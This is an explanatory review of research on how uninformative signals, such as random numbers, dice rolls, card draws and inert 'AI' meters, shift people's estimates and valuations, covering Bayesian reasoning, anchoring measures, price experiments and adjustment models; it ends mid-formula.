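# How scores that carry no information change people's judgments

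## What counts as feedback with no information

People often make judgments after seeing a number, a recommendation or a machine's assessment. Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied cases where that input is unrelated to the question, and in many of their experiments people's estimates, ratings and choices still moved towards it. The research covers numbers from a wheel of fortune, advice that experimenters openly call worthless, inert software that users believe is artificial intelligence, and invented scores in medicine and criminal justice. The effects are large in some of these settings and absent in others.

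A definition of feedback with no information has to specify the question, because a signal can be informative about one thing and not another. In a small pilot reported in *Dice in the Black Box* (Springer, Hollis and Whittaker, 2018), 12 people wrote about recent emotional events while a meter on the page moved, supposedly because an algorithm was reading the mood of the text. The meter's movements were in fact random, but the writers' median rating of its accuracy was 5 on a scale from 1 to 7, or "slightly accurate". The meter moved only when someone typed a word of more than four letters, so an onlooker could have learned from it that the writer was typing, but not how the writer felt.

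### The likelihood ratio

Uninformative feedback is a signal that is equally likely whatever the truth about the question. Probability theory makes this exact through Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence. Take a claim, such as "the writer is in a good mood", and a signal, such as "the gauge rises". The odds of a claim are its probability divided by the probability that it is false, and the theorem gives

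odds after the signal = odds before × P(signal | claim true) / P(signal | claim false)

where P(signal | claim true) is the probability of seeing the signal if the claim is true. The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. If its two halves are equal, the ratio is 1 and the odds stay where they were. In the terms of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003), evidence that leaves the probability of a claim unchanged is irrelevant to that claim.

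Suppose a friend looks over the writer's shoulder and starts out 70 percent confident that the writer is in a good mood. The gauge rises half the time when people are in a good mood and half the time when they are in a bad one. It now rises. The friend's new probability should be

(0.7 × 0.5) / (0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 0.35 / 0.50 = 0.7

which is the old one. The result does not depend on the gauge behaving like a coin. If it rose 90 percent of the time in either mood, the sum would be 0.63 / 0.90, again 0.7. A gauge stuck permanently on "positive" would do no better. Randomness is one way to make feedback uninformative, and a constant output is another.

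The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Bayes' Theorem* works through an example of an informative test, a drug test in a population where 3 percent of people use heroin. The test is positive for 95 percent of users and 10 percent of nonusers. The likelihood ratio of a positive result is therefore 0.95 / 0.10, or 9.5, and a positive result raises the probability of heroin use from 3 percent to about 23 percent. If the test were instead positive for 95 percent of both users and nonusers, a positive result would leave the probability at 3 percent, even though the test's maker could truthfully advertise that it catches 95 percent of users.

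Many of the experiments ask people to estimate a quantity, such as the percentage of United Nations members that are African. A signal carries no information about that quantity if it is equally likely under every possible answer. A number from a fair wheel of fortune meets that condition, because the wheel stops on 65 just as often whether the true share is 25 percent or 45 percent.

### What the person believes about the signal

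The likelihood ratio above describes how a signal actually relates to the truth, but people can only reason from their beliefs about that relation, and those beliefs can be wrong.

Feedback is transparently random when it carries no information and the person who sees it knows that. For example, someone who rolls a die and then estimates the length of a river has no reason to think the roll is related to the length. A coherent reasoner, meaning one whose degrees of belief obey the laws of probability, should assign the roll a likelihood ratio of 1 and leave the estimate unchanged. If people's estimates still move towards the number rolled, they are making a mistake by their own standards.

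The writers with the mood gauge, by contrast, had reason to believe that their empty signal was informative, because the researchers had told them it was. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* uses medical tests to illustrate that what a reading means depends on background claims about how the device produces it. If the friend in the example accepts the researchers' description, the friend might suppose that the gauge rises for 80 percent of people in a good mood and for 30 percent of people in a bad one. A rise should then take the friend's probability of a good mood from 70 percent to 0.56 / 0.65, about 86 percent, which is sound reasoning from a false description of the gauge.

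Doubt makes this shift smaller but doesn't remove it. If the friend thinks the gauge is equally likely to work as described or to move at random, a rise should still lift the probability of a good mood from 70 to about 79 percent. The readings should also change how much the friend trusts the gauge. If the needle falls, the probability that the gauge works should drop from 50 to about 41 percent, because the friend had thought a good mood more likely. So a false description can justify an initial shift in judgment, but not undiminished trust in a gauge that keeps contradicting what a person has good reason to believe.

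How to interpret each experiment depends heavily on what the participants knew about the signal. If the experimenter misdescribed it, a shift in their judgments may show only that they believed the experimenter. The same shift is much harder to justify if they saw a die roll determine the signal.

A signal can also be accurate and have no bearing on the decision. The height of a mountain doesn't depend on the length of a river on another continent, so the likelihood ratio it gives for any claim about the river's length is 1. A coherent reasoner who sees this should ignore the height just as they would ignore the die. Yasseri and Reher (2019), in *Fooling with facts*, ran a check of this kind in a mobile game whose players predict things like flight times and share prices. In eight questions, every player saw a hint that was irrelevant to the outcome. Players generally noticed this and did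 not follow the hint blindly. That is mildly reassuring, though the check was a control for lazy answering in a study about something else.

Irrelevant numbers can be hard to separate from apparently relevant ones, because people tend to assume that others mention numbers for a reason. A survey question might begin, "Is the tallest redwood more or less than 1,000 feet tall?" Even if the researcher picked 1,000 arbitrarily, a participant may take it as a hint that redwoods are about that tall. Shifting an estimate toward 1,000 would then be a reasonable response to a misunderstanding. Using a die or a wheel in plain view to choose the number prevents this misunderstanding, provided the participant believes that the draw is fair.

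### Wrong feedback and empty feedback

On a question with two possible answers, an adviser who is always wrong is more useful than one who is right half the time, provided you know the adviser's record. Suppose an adviser picks between A and B and is right half the time, whichever answer is correct. The adviser recommends A with probability 0.5 whether A or B is correct, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the recommendation is worthless. An adviser who is always wrong recommends A with probability 0 if A is correct and with probability 1 if B is correct. The likelihood ratio is 0, so a recommendation of A rules A out, and you can choose B. By the same logic, an adviser who is right 20 percent of the time is exactly as useful as one who is right 80 percent of the time.

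An adviser who is always wrong is useful only to someone who knows the adviser's record. Someone who trusts that adviser will do far worse than someone who follows a coin flip. Misleading feedback therefore does more harm than uninformative feedback to people who trust it, and less to people who know how it misleads. Experiments that reverse a score or plant an error test how people respond to misinformation. To test how people respond to a signal with no information, researchers have to make the signal independent of the truth.

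How informative advice is depends on the number of options as well as the adviser's accuracy. With four equally likely answers, random advice is right 25 percent of the time, so an adviser who is right half the time is quite informative, raising the probability of the recommended answer from 25 to 50 percent. An adviser who is always wrong eliminates only one answer and leaves the other three with a probability of one third each.

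Feedback can be correct most of the time and still carry no information. In a town where it rains one day in ten, a forecaster who always predicts a dry day is right 90 percent of the time. The forecast is the same whether or not it will rain, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and it should not change anyone's estimate of the chance of rain.

### Anchoring and the placebo effect

Much of the literature concerns two effects that are easy to confuse, because in both of them something that carries no information can change an outcome. One is anchoring, the shift of a judgment towards a number, called an anchor, that the person saw beforehand on the same or a similar scale. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman introduced the idea in 1974. An anchor need not be uninformative. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), a study of pathologists working with AI estimates,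 describes anchoring as the disproportionate influence of an initial piece of information, whether or not it is accurate or relevant. Some movement towards an informative anchor is sensible, and it is hard to say how much is too much, but people should not move at all towards an anchor they know to be uninformative.

A placebo effect is a real change in experience or performance that comes from expecting something inert to help. The standard example is a pill with no drug in it that eases pain. Benedetti (2025), in *The concept of placebo/nocebo response and effect*, names expectation and learning among the principal mechanisms. Through learning, a person who has often felt better after a pill of a certain shape and colour may feel better after a sugar pill that looks the same. Doctors call a harmful effect of this kind a nocebo effect. In trials of migraine drugs, patients on placebo reported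 side effects that matched the drug under test. Among the placebo groups, only those in the anticonvulsant trials reported loss of appetite and memory trouble, which are typical side effects of anticonvulsants.

In anchoring, a number pulls an estimate towards it, while in the placebo effect, an expectation changes what a person feels or can do. Someone who sees 65 on a wheel may then give a higher figure for Africa's share of the United Nations, but the actual share stays the same. Someone whose headache fades after a sugar pill does have less of a headache, and may report it accurately. The mood gauge could work either way. A writer who sees a high reading and then rates the week as a good one may have shifted the answer towards the gauge or may actually feel better, and a single mood rating is not enough to tell which.

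### Measuring the shift

The usual measure for anchors is the anchoring index. Researchers show one group a high anchor and another group a low one, and compute

anchoring index = (median estimate of high group − median estimate of low group) / (high anchor − low anchor)

An anchoring index of 0 means that the anchors made no difference, and an index of 1 means that the median estimates differed by as much as the anchors did. In the wheel-of-fortune experiment on African countries in the United Nations, the anchors were 10 and 65 and the median estimates were 25 and 45, so the index is 20/55, or about 0.36.

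Jacowitz and Kahneman (1995), in *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks*, proposed a method for choosing the anchors. A calibration group first answers the questions with no anchor. The researchers then set the low anchor at the 15th percentile of those answers and the high anchor at the 85th, which makes questions about rivers and populations comparable, so researchers can pool them. The choice of anchors matters because the index depends on the gap between them. If the same 20-point difference in medians had come from anchors ten times as far apart, the index would be under 0.04. Yasseri and Reher found that the response to an anchor levels off as this gap widens, so extreme anchors tend to produce a low index even when they change people's estimates a lot.

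The index also varies with the question. *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a dataset of more than 2,000 people's answers to over 500 questions, includes two anchoring items. For the number of African countries in the United Nations, anchors of 65 and 12 produced mean estimates of 48.22 and 26.36. For the height of the tallest redwood, anchors of 1,000 and 85 feet produced means of about 839 and 165 feet. Calculated with means instead of medians, the index is about 0.41 for the first question and 0.74 for the second. A few extreme answers affect means more than medians, so these figures are only roughly comparable with the 0.36 from the wheel.

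Averages across many questions need similar care. Yasseri and Reher calculated a mean index of 0.61 for their game, compared with 0.49 in Jacowitz and Kahneman's work. But most of the game's anchors were true and relevant facts, such as the longest or shortest time the same flight had taken over ten days. Players who relied on them were partly using evidence, so 0.61 doesn't measure error alone.

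Where people give an estimate, see advice and then revise, researchers use the weight of advice, the share of the distance from the first estimate to the advice that the person moves:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If the first estimate is 100, the advice is 200 and the final estimate is 120, the weight of advice is 20/100, or 0.2. Someone who ignores the advice scores 0 and someone who adopts it entirely scores 1. The weight of advice is calculated for one person on one question, whereas the anchoring index compares groups. Rosbach and colleagues point out that the weight is undefined when the advice equals the first estimate, and that it can fall outside the range from 0 to 1. In the example, a final estimate of 80 would give −0.2. Many researchers change such values to 0 or 1, whichever is nearer, which can distort the average.

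The average can also hide how individuals behave. Studies typically report a mean of about 0.3, but *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* repeats a warning from the researchers Soll and Larrick that this mean may not describe any individual. If seven people in ten ignore the advice and three copy it, the mean is 0.3 even though nobody moved 30 percent of the way toward the advice.

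A weight above zero is also not a sign of bias in itself. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 participants. People moved 32 percent of the way towards advisers whose description suggested low quality, 37 percent towards neutral ones and 48 percent towards those who sounded expert. Giving some weight to a low-quality adviser can be rational, because even a novice's guess usually contains some information. The average of two independent estimates is usually more accurate than one, so it is rational to move halfway towards an equally good adviser. The rational weight is zero only when the advice is uninformative and the person knows it.

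Even then, researchers need a comparison group that estimates twice without advice, to show how much people change their answers anyway. Someone may move from 100 to 120 just by thinking again, and if the useless advice happened to be 200, the formula would give that advice a weight of 0.2. Medicine has the same problem. Benedetti separates the placebo response, which is all the improvement that follows a placebo, including natural recovery, from the placebo effect, which is only the psychological part. If pain falls by three points in patients who take a sugar pill and by one point in patients who take nothing, the response is three points and the effect is two. Most clinical trials have no untreated group, so they cannot measure the placebo effect.

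## Experiments with random numbers

Research on random numbers and judgment goes back to an experiment that Tversky and Kahneman (1974) described in *Judgment under Uncertainty*. They asked people to estimate percentages, including the share of United Nations members that are African. For each question, participants watched an experimenter spin a wheel of fortune marked from 0 to 100, said whether the true percentage was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, and then gave an estimate. According to a later paper, *The Effect of Depth of Processing and Delay on the Anchoring Effect*, the researchers had secretly rigged the wheel to stop at 10 or 65. The median estimates of the African share were 25 percent after a 10 and 45 percent after a 65.

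The wheel was rigged mostly for convenience, since having only two possible numbers let the researchers compare two groups instead of a hundred tiny ones. Participants didn't know about the rigging, so they still had every reason to treat the number as random. The instructions are a bigger concern, because they told people to reach an estimate "by moving upward or downward from the given number", which nearly told them to start from the wheel's number. Someone who follows that instruction and stops at the first figure that seems reasonable will end up too near the starting number, even without believing that it had anything to do with Africa.

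### Plausible numbers

Jacowitz and Kahneman asked 156 introductory psychology students at Berkeley to estimate 15 quantities. They used a different kind of anchor, the 15th and 85th percentiles of the answers that a calibration group gave unaided. For the length of the Mississippi the anchors were 70 and 2,000 miles, which means that roughly one unaided student in seven had put the river at 70 miles or less. The median estimate was 800 miles without an anchor, 300 miles after the low anchor and 1,500 miles after the high one. The anchoring index for this question is therefore 1,200/1,930, or about 0.62. The river is about 2,320 miles long, so the high anchor happened to improve people's answers.

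Students in this experiment read a question containing a number that quite a few of their classmates would have believed. The number did not come from a wheel or dice. When people now call anchoring a robust effect, they are relying mostly on experiments like this one.

The largest test of anchoring came from the Many Labs project, in which Klein and colleagues (2014) re-ran 13 well-known psychology experiments on about 5,000 people in 36 samples. Several of the effects failed to appear, but anchoring appeared on all four estimation questions, with a larger reported effect size than in the original 1995 study. In raw units, though, the gap between the high-anchor and low-anchor groups was smaller than in 1995 on every question. The effect size can grow while the gap shrinks because it is the gap divided by the spread of individual answers. The two effect sizes were also calculated differently,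 since the 1995 figure is an average correlation over 15 questions.

Klein and colleagues changed the procedure by telling one group that Mount Everest is higher than 2,000 feet, instead of asking whether it is higher or lower. They told another group a height that it falls short of. Both statements were true. Taken literally, the first could only raise people's estimates, because it rules out only low answers, and the second could only lower them. Yet the people who saw the low number gave the lower estimates, as they do in anchoring. Perhaps the number influenced them without their noticing. Or, as with the redwood question in the previous section, they may have taken it as a hint about the true height, which misled them only because the experimenters had picked a very loose limit.

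The shift was also larger when people knew less. It was very large for the number of babies born per day in the United States, which few people know even roughly, and small for the distance from San Francisco to New York. We would expect this pattern if people treated the number as a hint, since a hint should count for more when you have little else to go on.

Plausible numbers of unstated origin produce large shifts in people's answers, and these results replicate. The evidence is much less consistent on whether openly random numbers can also shift answers. For factual questions, Frederick, Mochon and Danilowitz (2013) compared numbers included in the question with obviously arbitrary ones, the first digits of the serial numbers on receipts in people's wallets. The arbitrary numbers had a weaker effect. The statistician Andrew Gelman repeats the African-countries question in class with a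 printed note that a computer picked the number at random. He reports that students' answers generally shift in the expected direction, though a classroom demonstration is weak evidence. Most of the careful work on openly random numbers has been about prices.

### Social security digits and the price of wine

Economists took an interest because their theories assume that people know roughly what things are worth to them. If a meaningless number can change what someone will pay for a bottle of wine, it isn't clear what the demand for wine measures. Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003), in *Coherent Arbitrariness*, tested for this effect on 55 MBA students at the first meeting of a market research course. They showed the students two computer accessories, two bottles of wine, a design book and a box of Belgian chocolates, with an average shop price of about $70. Each student turned the last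 two digits of their social security number into a dollar price and said whether they would buy each product at that price. Then they stated the most they would pay for each one.

The answers had consequences, because a random device decided whether a sale would go by the yes-or-no answer or by the stated maximum. In the second case the researchers used the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak procedure, in which the experimenter draws a price at random. If the price is below your stated maximum, you buy at that price, and if it is above, you buy nothing. Your best policy is therefore to state your true maximum. Suppose the wine is worth $12 to you. If you claim $20 and the draw is $16, you pay $16 for something worth $12. If you claim $8 and the draw is $10, you miss the chance to buy it for $2 less than it is worth to you.

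Students whose digits were above the median stated prices between 57 and 107 percent higher than the others did. The fifth of the class with the highest digits would pay $56 on average for a cordless keyboard, and the fifth with the lowest would pay $16. For the cheaper wine, the figures were about $28 and $9. The correlation between digits and price ran from 0.32 to 0.52 and was statistically significant for all six products. Still, more than 95 percent of the students valued the keyboard above the trackball, and the better wine above the cheaper one. The paper's title refers to this pattern, in which prices were arbitrary in level but coherent in order.

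Each fifth of the class contained only 11 people, and the averages did not rise smoothly. For the cheaper wine, they were about $9, $14, $13, $15 and $28, from lowest digits to highest, so much of the effect came from the 11 students with the highest digits. With groups this small, a few wine lovers with high digits could inflate the ratio considerably.

Ariely and colleagues ran five more experiments in which people listened to an annoying noise for money. In one of them, 132 people at MIT heard a 30-second scream and said whether they would listen to it again for a stated sum, which was 10 cents for some and 50 cents for others. They then named the lowest payment they would accept for further noises. The average was about 40 cents after the low sum, 60 cents after the high one and 44 cents among people who had seen neither. The sum was not random from the participants' point of view, because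 an experimenter had mentioned it and they might have taken it for the going rate.

Social security digits are less obviously arbitrary than a die roll, but more obviously arbitrary than a number the experimenter suggests. The digits have no bearing on wine, but people don't always recognize that. In one of Chapman and Johnson's experiments (1999), about a third of the participants thought such digits were informative, and in another, 57 percent thought the experimenter wanted the number to influence them.

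Bergman and colleagues (2010) repeated the design with 116 undergraduates in Sweden, again using social security digits but with prices in kronor. The digits significantly affected offers for five of the six products. Students with the highest digits offered 2.7 times as much for the book as those with the lowest, and 2.1 times as much for the chocolates. A krona was worth about 17 cents then, so the highest possible anchor was about $16, well within what a person might pay for most of the goods.

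### Numbers from a spreadsheet and a die

The first serious failure came from Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis (2012), in *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments*. Willingness to pay (WTP) is the highest price at which someone would buy, and willingness to accept (WTA) is the lowest at which they would sell. Some students in a pilot had worried about the privacy of their social security numbers, so the researchers instead had each student press a key to generate a random number from 0 to 99 in a spreadsheet. They rolled dice only after the students had answered, to draw the sale price and choose which goods were at stake.

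In the first experiment, 79 students at UCLA said whether they would sell each of six goods for a random price and then gave their lowest selling price. The correlations between the two prices ran from −0.11 to 0.21, and only one was statistically significant. It was for a financial calculator, for which students with the highest random prices asked 2.9 times as much as those with the lowest. For the other goods the ratio was between 1.1 and 1.4. In the second experiment, 78 students priced goods as buyers instead of sellers, and every correlation was close to zero. This time the calculator had the lowest ratio of the six, 0.7, which suggests that its earlier result was a fluke. The third experiment left out the explanation of the pricing procedure, in case it had been weakening the anchor's effect, but the effects stayed weak. In the fourth, 108 students priced simple lottery tickets, such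 as an even chance of $100 or nothing, and the largest correlation was 0.08.

Fudenberg and colleagues concluded that the anchoring effect was real but small, because all six ratios in their first experiment were above 1, which they thought unlikely if the number had no influence. But the same students priced all six goods and kept the same random number throughout. If the students with high numbers happened to be people who ask a lot for everything, all six ratios would rise together, so they aren't six separate pieces of evidence.

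The design also gave sellers a reason to cheat, since their yes-or-no answers might count and they could benefit from copying down a higher number than the one on the screen. One participant complained that others were doing this. The researchers dropped eight suspicious entries, along with answers that showed confusion, and the results barely changed.

In *On the effect of anchoring on valuations*, Ioannidis, Offerman and Sloof (2020) removed that possibility and used a much bigger sample. An experimenter visited each of 316 participants in a closed cubicle with a ten-sided die. The participant rolled it twice, once for euros and once for tenths of a euro, so that a six and a four made €6.40, and the experimenter checked that the number went into the computer correctly. The participant said whether they would sell a bottle of wine for that price, and then stated their lowest selling price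 under the same kind of truth-inducing procedure. The researchers had planned a further phase to test whether trading in a market would wear away the anchoring effect.

The die rolls had no detectable effect on asking prices, so there was no effect for the market to reduce. Participants with above-median rolls asked €6.07 on average and those with below-median rolls asked €5.79, a difference well within what chance would produce. An extra euro on the die raised the asking price by about 2 cents, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −10 to +14 cents. Neither removing the 51 people whose two answers contradicted each other nor splitting the sample by gender, field of study or which of four wines they saw changed the result.

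The study was large enough for its null result to be informative. Ioannidis and colleagues had a 99 percent chance of detecting an effect of the size they planned for, and the top of their confidence interval lies below the effects other researchers have found with cards and social security digits. One limit is that most students in Amsterdam are familiar with wine that costs €6 or €7.50 a bottle in a shop, and people may be easier to sway about goods they have never bought.

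### Numbers from a deck of cards

Openly random numbers can change the prices people offer, which is evidence against the explanation that people follow only numbers they take to be informative. In *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments*, Yoon, Fong and Dimoka (2019) gave 116 students either the last two digits of their own social security number or a card from a deck numbered 0 to 99, and had them state buying prices for six goods. Overall, each extra dollar in the anchor, the number they were given, raised the average price by 19 cents. The cards had about as large an effect as the social security digits, at about 21 cents against 18.

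Their second experiment used only cards. They told one class of students that they were learning a market research method and another that they were in an experiment, because people who know they are in an experiment might be more suspicious of the number. The cover story made no difference, and each extra dollar on the card raised students' valuations by 23 cents. In the third experiment, 216 students drew a different card for each product, so the effect could not have come from copying the same number six times. Some of them also wrote down what they had paid for similar things in the past. Neither change reduced the effect, which was 26 cents per dollar.

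Each ratio below is the average price given by the fifth of people with the highest numbers, divided by the average price given by the fifth with the lowest. A ratio of 1 means no effect.

| Experiment | Source of the number | People | Task | Ratio, highest to lowest fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ariely and colleagues | Social security digits | 55 | Buying | 2.2 to 3.5 |
| Bergman and colleagues | Social security digits | 116 | Buying | 2.1 and 2.7 (two of six goods) |
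| Fudenberg and colleagues, first | Spreadsheet | 79 | Selling | 1.1 to 1.4 for five goods, 2.9 for one |
| Fudenberg and colleagues, second | Spreadsheet | 78 | Buying | 0.7 to 1.4 |
| Yoon and colleagues, second | Deck of cards | 82 | Buying | 1.3 to 2.2 |
| Ioannidis and colleagues | Ten-sided die | 316 | Selling | 1.07 |

The two results that are hardest to reconcile come from the second experiment of Fudenberg and colleagues and the second of Yoon and colleagues. In both, American undergraduates stated buying prices for similar goods after seeing a random number from 0 to 99. Fudenberg and colleagues found no effect, but Yoon and colleagues found a clear one. When Yoon and colleagues pooled the data, they found that the difference between the two experiments was too large to be due to chance.

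They did find a partial explanation in the range of the anchors. In their own first experiment, $25 for the chocolates was more than 91 percent of people would pay, and $75 was more than 99 percent would pay. Both anchors were too high, so there is little reason for them to have different effects. For the keyboard, $25 was at the 24th percentile of what people would pay and $75 at the 91st, so the two anchors covered most of the sensible prices. Anchoring was stronger for goods like the keyboard, and the anchors for the goods that Fudenberg and colleagues used had the narrowest spread in percentiles. But the spread accounts for only a small part of the gap, and it can't explain the null result with the die. The die gave prices from nothing to €9.90 for a bottle that people valued at about €6, so the anchors covered the plausible range.

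Random numbers may also affect buying and selling prices differently, but studies disagree on which they affect more. Simonson and Drolet (2004) found that social security digits affected buying prices but not selling prices, while Sugden, Zheng and Zizzo (2013) found more anchoring in selling prices than in buying prices.

### Pooling the price studies

Ioannidis and colleagues ran a small meta-analysis to explain the conflict. They searched the 1,493 papers that cited Ariely and colleagues, kept the 19 with real payoffs, and sorted the anchors into three kinds. Informative anchors included a suggested donation. Uninformative anchors came from a random procedure that the experimenter had fully explained. Questionable anchors, such as social security digits, were meant to be meaningless, but participants might have read something into them. Prices moved in the studies with informative or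 questionable anchors, but the average effect of uninformative anchors was close to zero, with a narrow margin of error. Ioannidis and colleagues concluded that the problem is less that a number sticks in people's minds than that people mistake a meaningless number for a relevant one.

The conclusion depends on which experiments go in which group. They put only two papers in the uninformative group, their own and that of Fudenberg and colleagues. They counted the card draws of Yoon and colleagues as questionable because, they argued, the instructions never ruled out a link between card and price. Yet those instructions did say that the price would be "determined randomly", and the instructions in the spreadsheet experiments said little more than that the computer had generated the price randomly. It is hard to see why a spreadsheet counts as transparent and a deck of cards doesn't. If the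 card experiments were moved to the uninformative group, its average effect would no longer be zero.

They also found that questionable anchors moved prices more than informative ones did. They took this as a sign that people had read meaning into the questionable numbers, but if so, the openly informative ones should have moved prices at least as much.

*Anchoring in Economics* (Li, Maniadis and Sedikides, 2020) is a broader analysis of 53 studies from 24 articles, including many without real payoffs. It measured the correlation between the anchor and the price a person gave. The correlation averaged 0.27 overall, 0.42 for anchors with some relevance to the product, 0.28 for fixed numbers that the experimenter presented without explanation, and 0.21 for random numbers. This means that random anchors account for about 4 percent of the variation in people's prices, against roughly 17 percent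 for relevant anchors. The random group includes social security digits as well as spreadsheets, so the 0.21 is an average over procedures that gave very different results. The studies as a whole also differed by far more than chance would produce, which a single average conceals.

Two further patterns in their data suggest that the early results were inflated. Later studies tended to find smaller effects. There were also fewer small studies with small effects than expected, as would happen if such studies had gone unpublished, although a formal test for this imbalance was not significant. Yoon and colleagues, who looked at a narrower set of studies with real payoffs, found no sign of selective publication. Financial incentives, which economists often expect to correct such mistakes, made no clear difference in the main analysis by Li and colleagues.

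In *One Swallow Doesn't Make a Summer*, Maniadis, Tufano and List (2013) explain why a striking first result deserves caution. When they repeated the noise experiment, the effect was weaker and not statistically significant. They point out that the chance that a published finding is false depends on the significance level, how likely the effect was to begin with, how many researchers were looking for it and how good each experiment was at detecting it.

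Suppose an effect has a 10 percent chance of being real, and an experiment would detect it 80 percent of the time if it is real and find it by accident 5 percent of the time if it is not. A positive result has a likelihood ratio of 0.80/0.05, or 16, and raises the probability to 64 percent. A second, independent positive result raises it to about 97 percent. If the second experiment fails, its likelihood ratio is 0.20/0.95, or about 0.21, and the probability drops to about 27 percent. A couple of replications are therefore much better evidence than the fame of the original experiment. In this case the replications have had conflicting results, which may mean that the effect depends on some detail of the procedure that no one has yet identified.

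In *Anchoring on valuations and perceived informativeness* (2023), an online experiment, Konstantinos Ioannidis varied how much participants learned about the process that had produced a random number. He expected that participants who learned more would be less likely to mistake the number for a hint, and so would anchor on it less. Instead, they anchored on it more. Perhaps a long explanation makes the number seem important, or just keeps it in view for longer. Whatever the reason, the result casts doubt on the idea that people stop being influenced by a random number once they understand that it is random.

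### Dice in the courtroom and numbers in the background

Prices have no correct answer, but most people have some idea what wine costs. Criminal sentences are more open, because the law often gives judges a wide range to choose from. In *Playing Dice with Criminal Sentences* (Englich, Mussweiler and Strack, 2006), legal professionals rolled dice before choosing a sentence in a criminal case. The researchers had loaded the dice so that some people rolled a low number and others a high one, and those who rolled high chose longer sentences. As with the wheel, the loading was hidden, and a lawyer who thought the dice were fair had no reason to give the result any weight.

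This is close to the procedure that failed to change the price of wine in Amsterdam. Legal training evidently did not protect the participants. A professional who would accept anything within a range of several months as reasonable may also be easier to sway than someone who buys wine every week, but this is a guess, because the two experiments differ in many other ways. It seems clearer that lawyers, like everyone else, give more weight to numbers that bear on the case. Glöckner and Englich (2015) found that informative anchors, such as the judgments of judges and prosecutors, had a stronger effect than uninformative ones, such as a layperson's view of an unrelated case.

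In most of the experiments so far, people had to do something with the number before they gave their answer, if only to say yes or no to it. Some researchers have claimed that a number can affect people's answers just by being in the scene. The best-known claim comes from Critcher and Gilovich (2008), who reported that such numbers shifted people's estimates. In one of their studies, people said how much they would pay for a meal at a restaurant called either Studio 17 or Studio 97.

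When other researchers repeated one of Critcher and Gilovich's studies with a much larger sample, they found no effect. Li and colleagues grouped the restaurant experiments with others in which the number was on a different scale from the price, and found an average correlation of 0.14, with a confidence interval that includes zero. An older experiment by Wilson, Houston and colleagues (1996) suggests that a number people encounter only briefly has little effect. People who copied out an irrelevant number five times gave answers closer to it, but those who copied it once answered much like people who had seen no number.

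## Why a number might pull an estimate

Psychologists have offered four main explanations for why people's answers shift towards a number they have just seen. People may start from the number and stop adjusting too early. The number may remind them of facts that fit it, or change how large other numbers feel. People may also take the number as a hint. The right remedy depends on the cause. For example, more thinking time should help people who stop adjusting too early, but it would do little for people who think the number is a hint.

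A simpler idea is that any number people have recently seen pulls their next answer toward it. Bahník (2021) points out in *Anchoring without scale distortion* that the experiments supporting this idea tend not to replicate, which fits the weak results for background numbers in the previous section.

### Stopping too early

Tversky and Kahneman thought that people start from the number and adjust it, but not far enough. People can also come up with the starting number themselves. When Tversky and Kahneman asked people to estimate 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 5 × 6 × 7 × 8, some apparently multiplied the first few numbers and adjusted upwards. The first four numbers multiply to 24 and all eight to 40,320, so anyone who starts from 24 has to make a very large adjustment.

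Epley and Gilovich later described adjustment as a loop. An American estimating the boiling point of water on top of Mount Everest may start from 212°F, the boiling point at sea level, knowing that the answer must be lower. If 212 seems implausible, they subtract something and check again, repeating this until they reach a value that seems plausible. Someone who would accept anything between 150 and 190 stops at about 190, although the middle of that range is 170. Lewis, Gaertig and Simmons (2018) argue in *Extremeness Aversion Is a Cause of Anchoring* that people also stop early because they avoid answers that feel extreme.

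If people adjust in this way, they should end up closer to the starting number when they have less time, attention or motivation. Epley and Gilovich (2006) found this when people came up with the starting number themselves. Time pressure, distraction and alcohol made people adjust less, and paying them for accuracy made them adjust more. Payment usually made no difference when the experimenter supplied the number, so Epley and Gilovich concluded that supplied numbers work in some other way. Simmons, LeBoeuf and Nelson (2010) then found that payment increases adjustment from both kinds of number, but only if people know which way to adjust. Someone who has no idea whether a river is longer or shorter than 2,000 miles may try harder but only go back and forth.

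Jacowitz and Kahneman had already found a problem with this explanation. Only 15 percent of students who estimated without seeing an anchor gave a value above the high anchor. But when the researchers asked other students whether the true value was above or below that anchor, far more than 15 percent said above. The number had influenced people before anyone asked them for an estimate to adjust, although some may have found it plausible and just guessed.

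Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025) ran the strictest test of the role of time in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*. They ran four experiments with 898 people in total, and published their plans before collecting the data. In one experiment, 180 people estimated the lengths of rivers after reading that the true length was above or below some number. Half had two minutes for 30 rivers, and the other half had as long as they liked. The researchers analysed only the first six rivers, which everyone had time to answer. Estimates were 1,629 km longer after high numbers than after low ones under time pressure, and 1,507 km longer without it. The difference between these two effects is in the predicted direction, but chance could easily have produced it.

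In another experiment, 368 people answered questions from Jacowitz and Kahneman's list. Those under time pressure took about 4 seconds per question and the others about 10. The numbers had a large effect on both groups, and the time limit did not significantly change its size. The remaining two experiments used unusual response formats and did not produce ordinary anchoring, so they provide little evidence about how time affects it. In one, 290 people estimated distances between cities by marking a line, and their answers moved away from the number they had seen.

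People in a hurry may adjust faster instead of adjusting less, or the whole process may take only a second or two. Röseler and colleagues also used only numbers that they gave to participants, and didn't pay for accuracy, so their results don't directly contradict Epley and Gilovich's. Röseler and colleagues conclude that researchers should discard the current adjustment model, but they still consider adjustment the most promising basis for a better one.

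### Thinking only as long as it pays

Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues (2017), in *The anchoring bias reflects rational use of cognitive resources*, argue that stopping early can be a sensible use of limited thinking time. In their model, a person starts at the anchor and repeatedly considers a small random change to the estimate. They always accept a change that makes the estimate more plausible, and sometimes accept one that makes it less plausible. If the new value is half as plausible as the current one, for example, they accept it half the time. After enough steps the starting point no longer matters, but each step takes time and achieves less than the one before. On average,

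estimate after t steps ≈ r^t × anchor + (1 − r^t) × settled estimate

where the settled estimate is the answer the person would reach with unlimited time, and r is the share of the distance that remains after each step.

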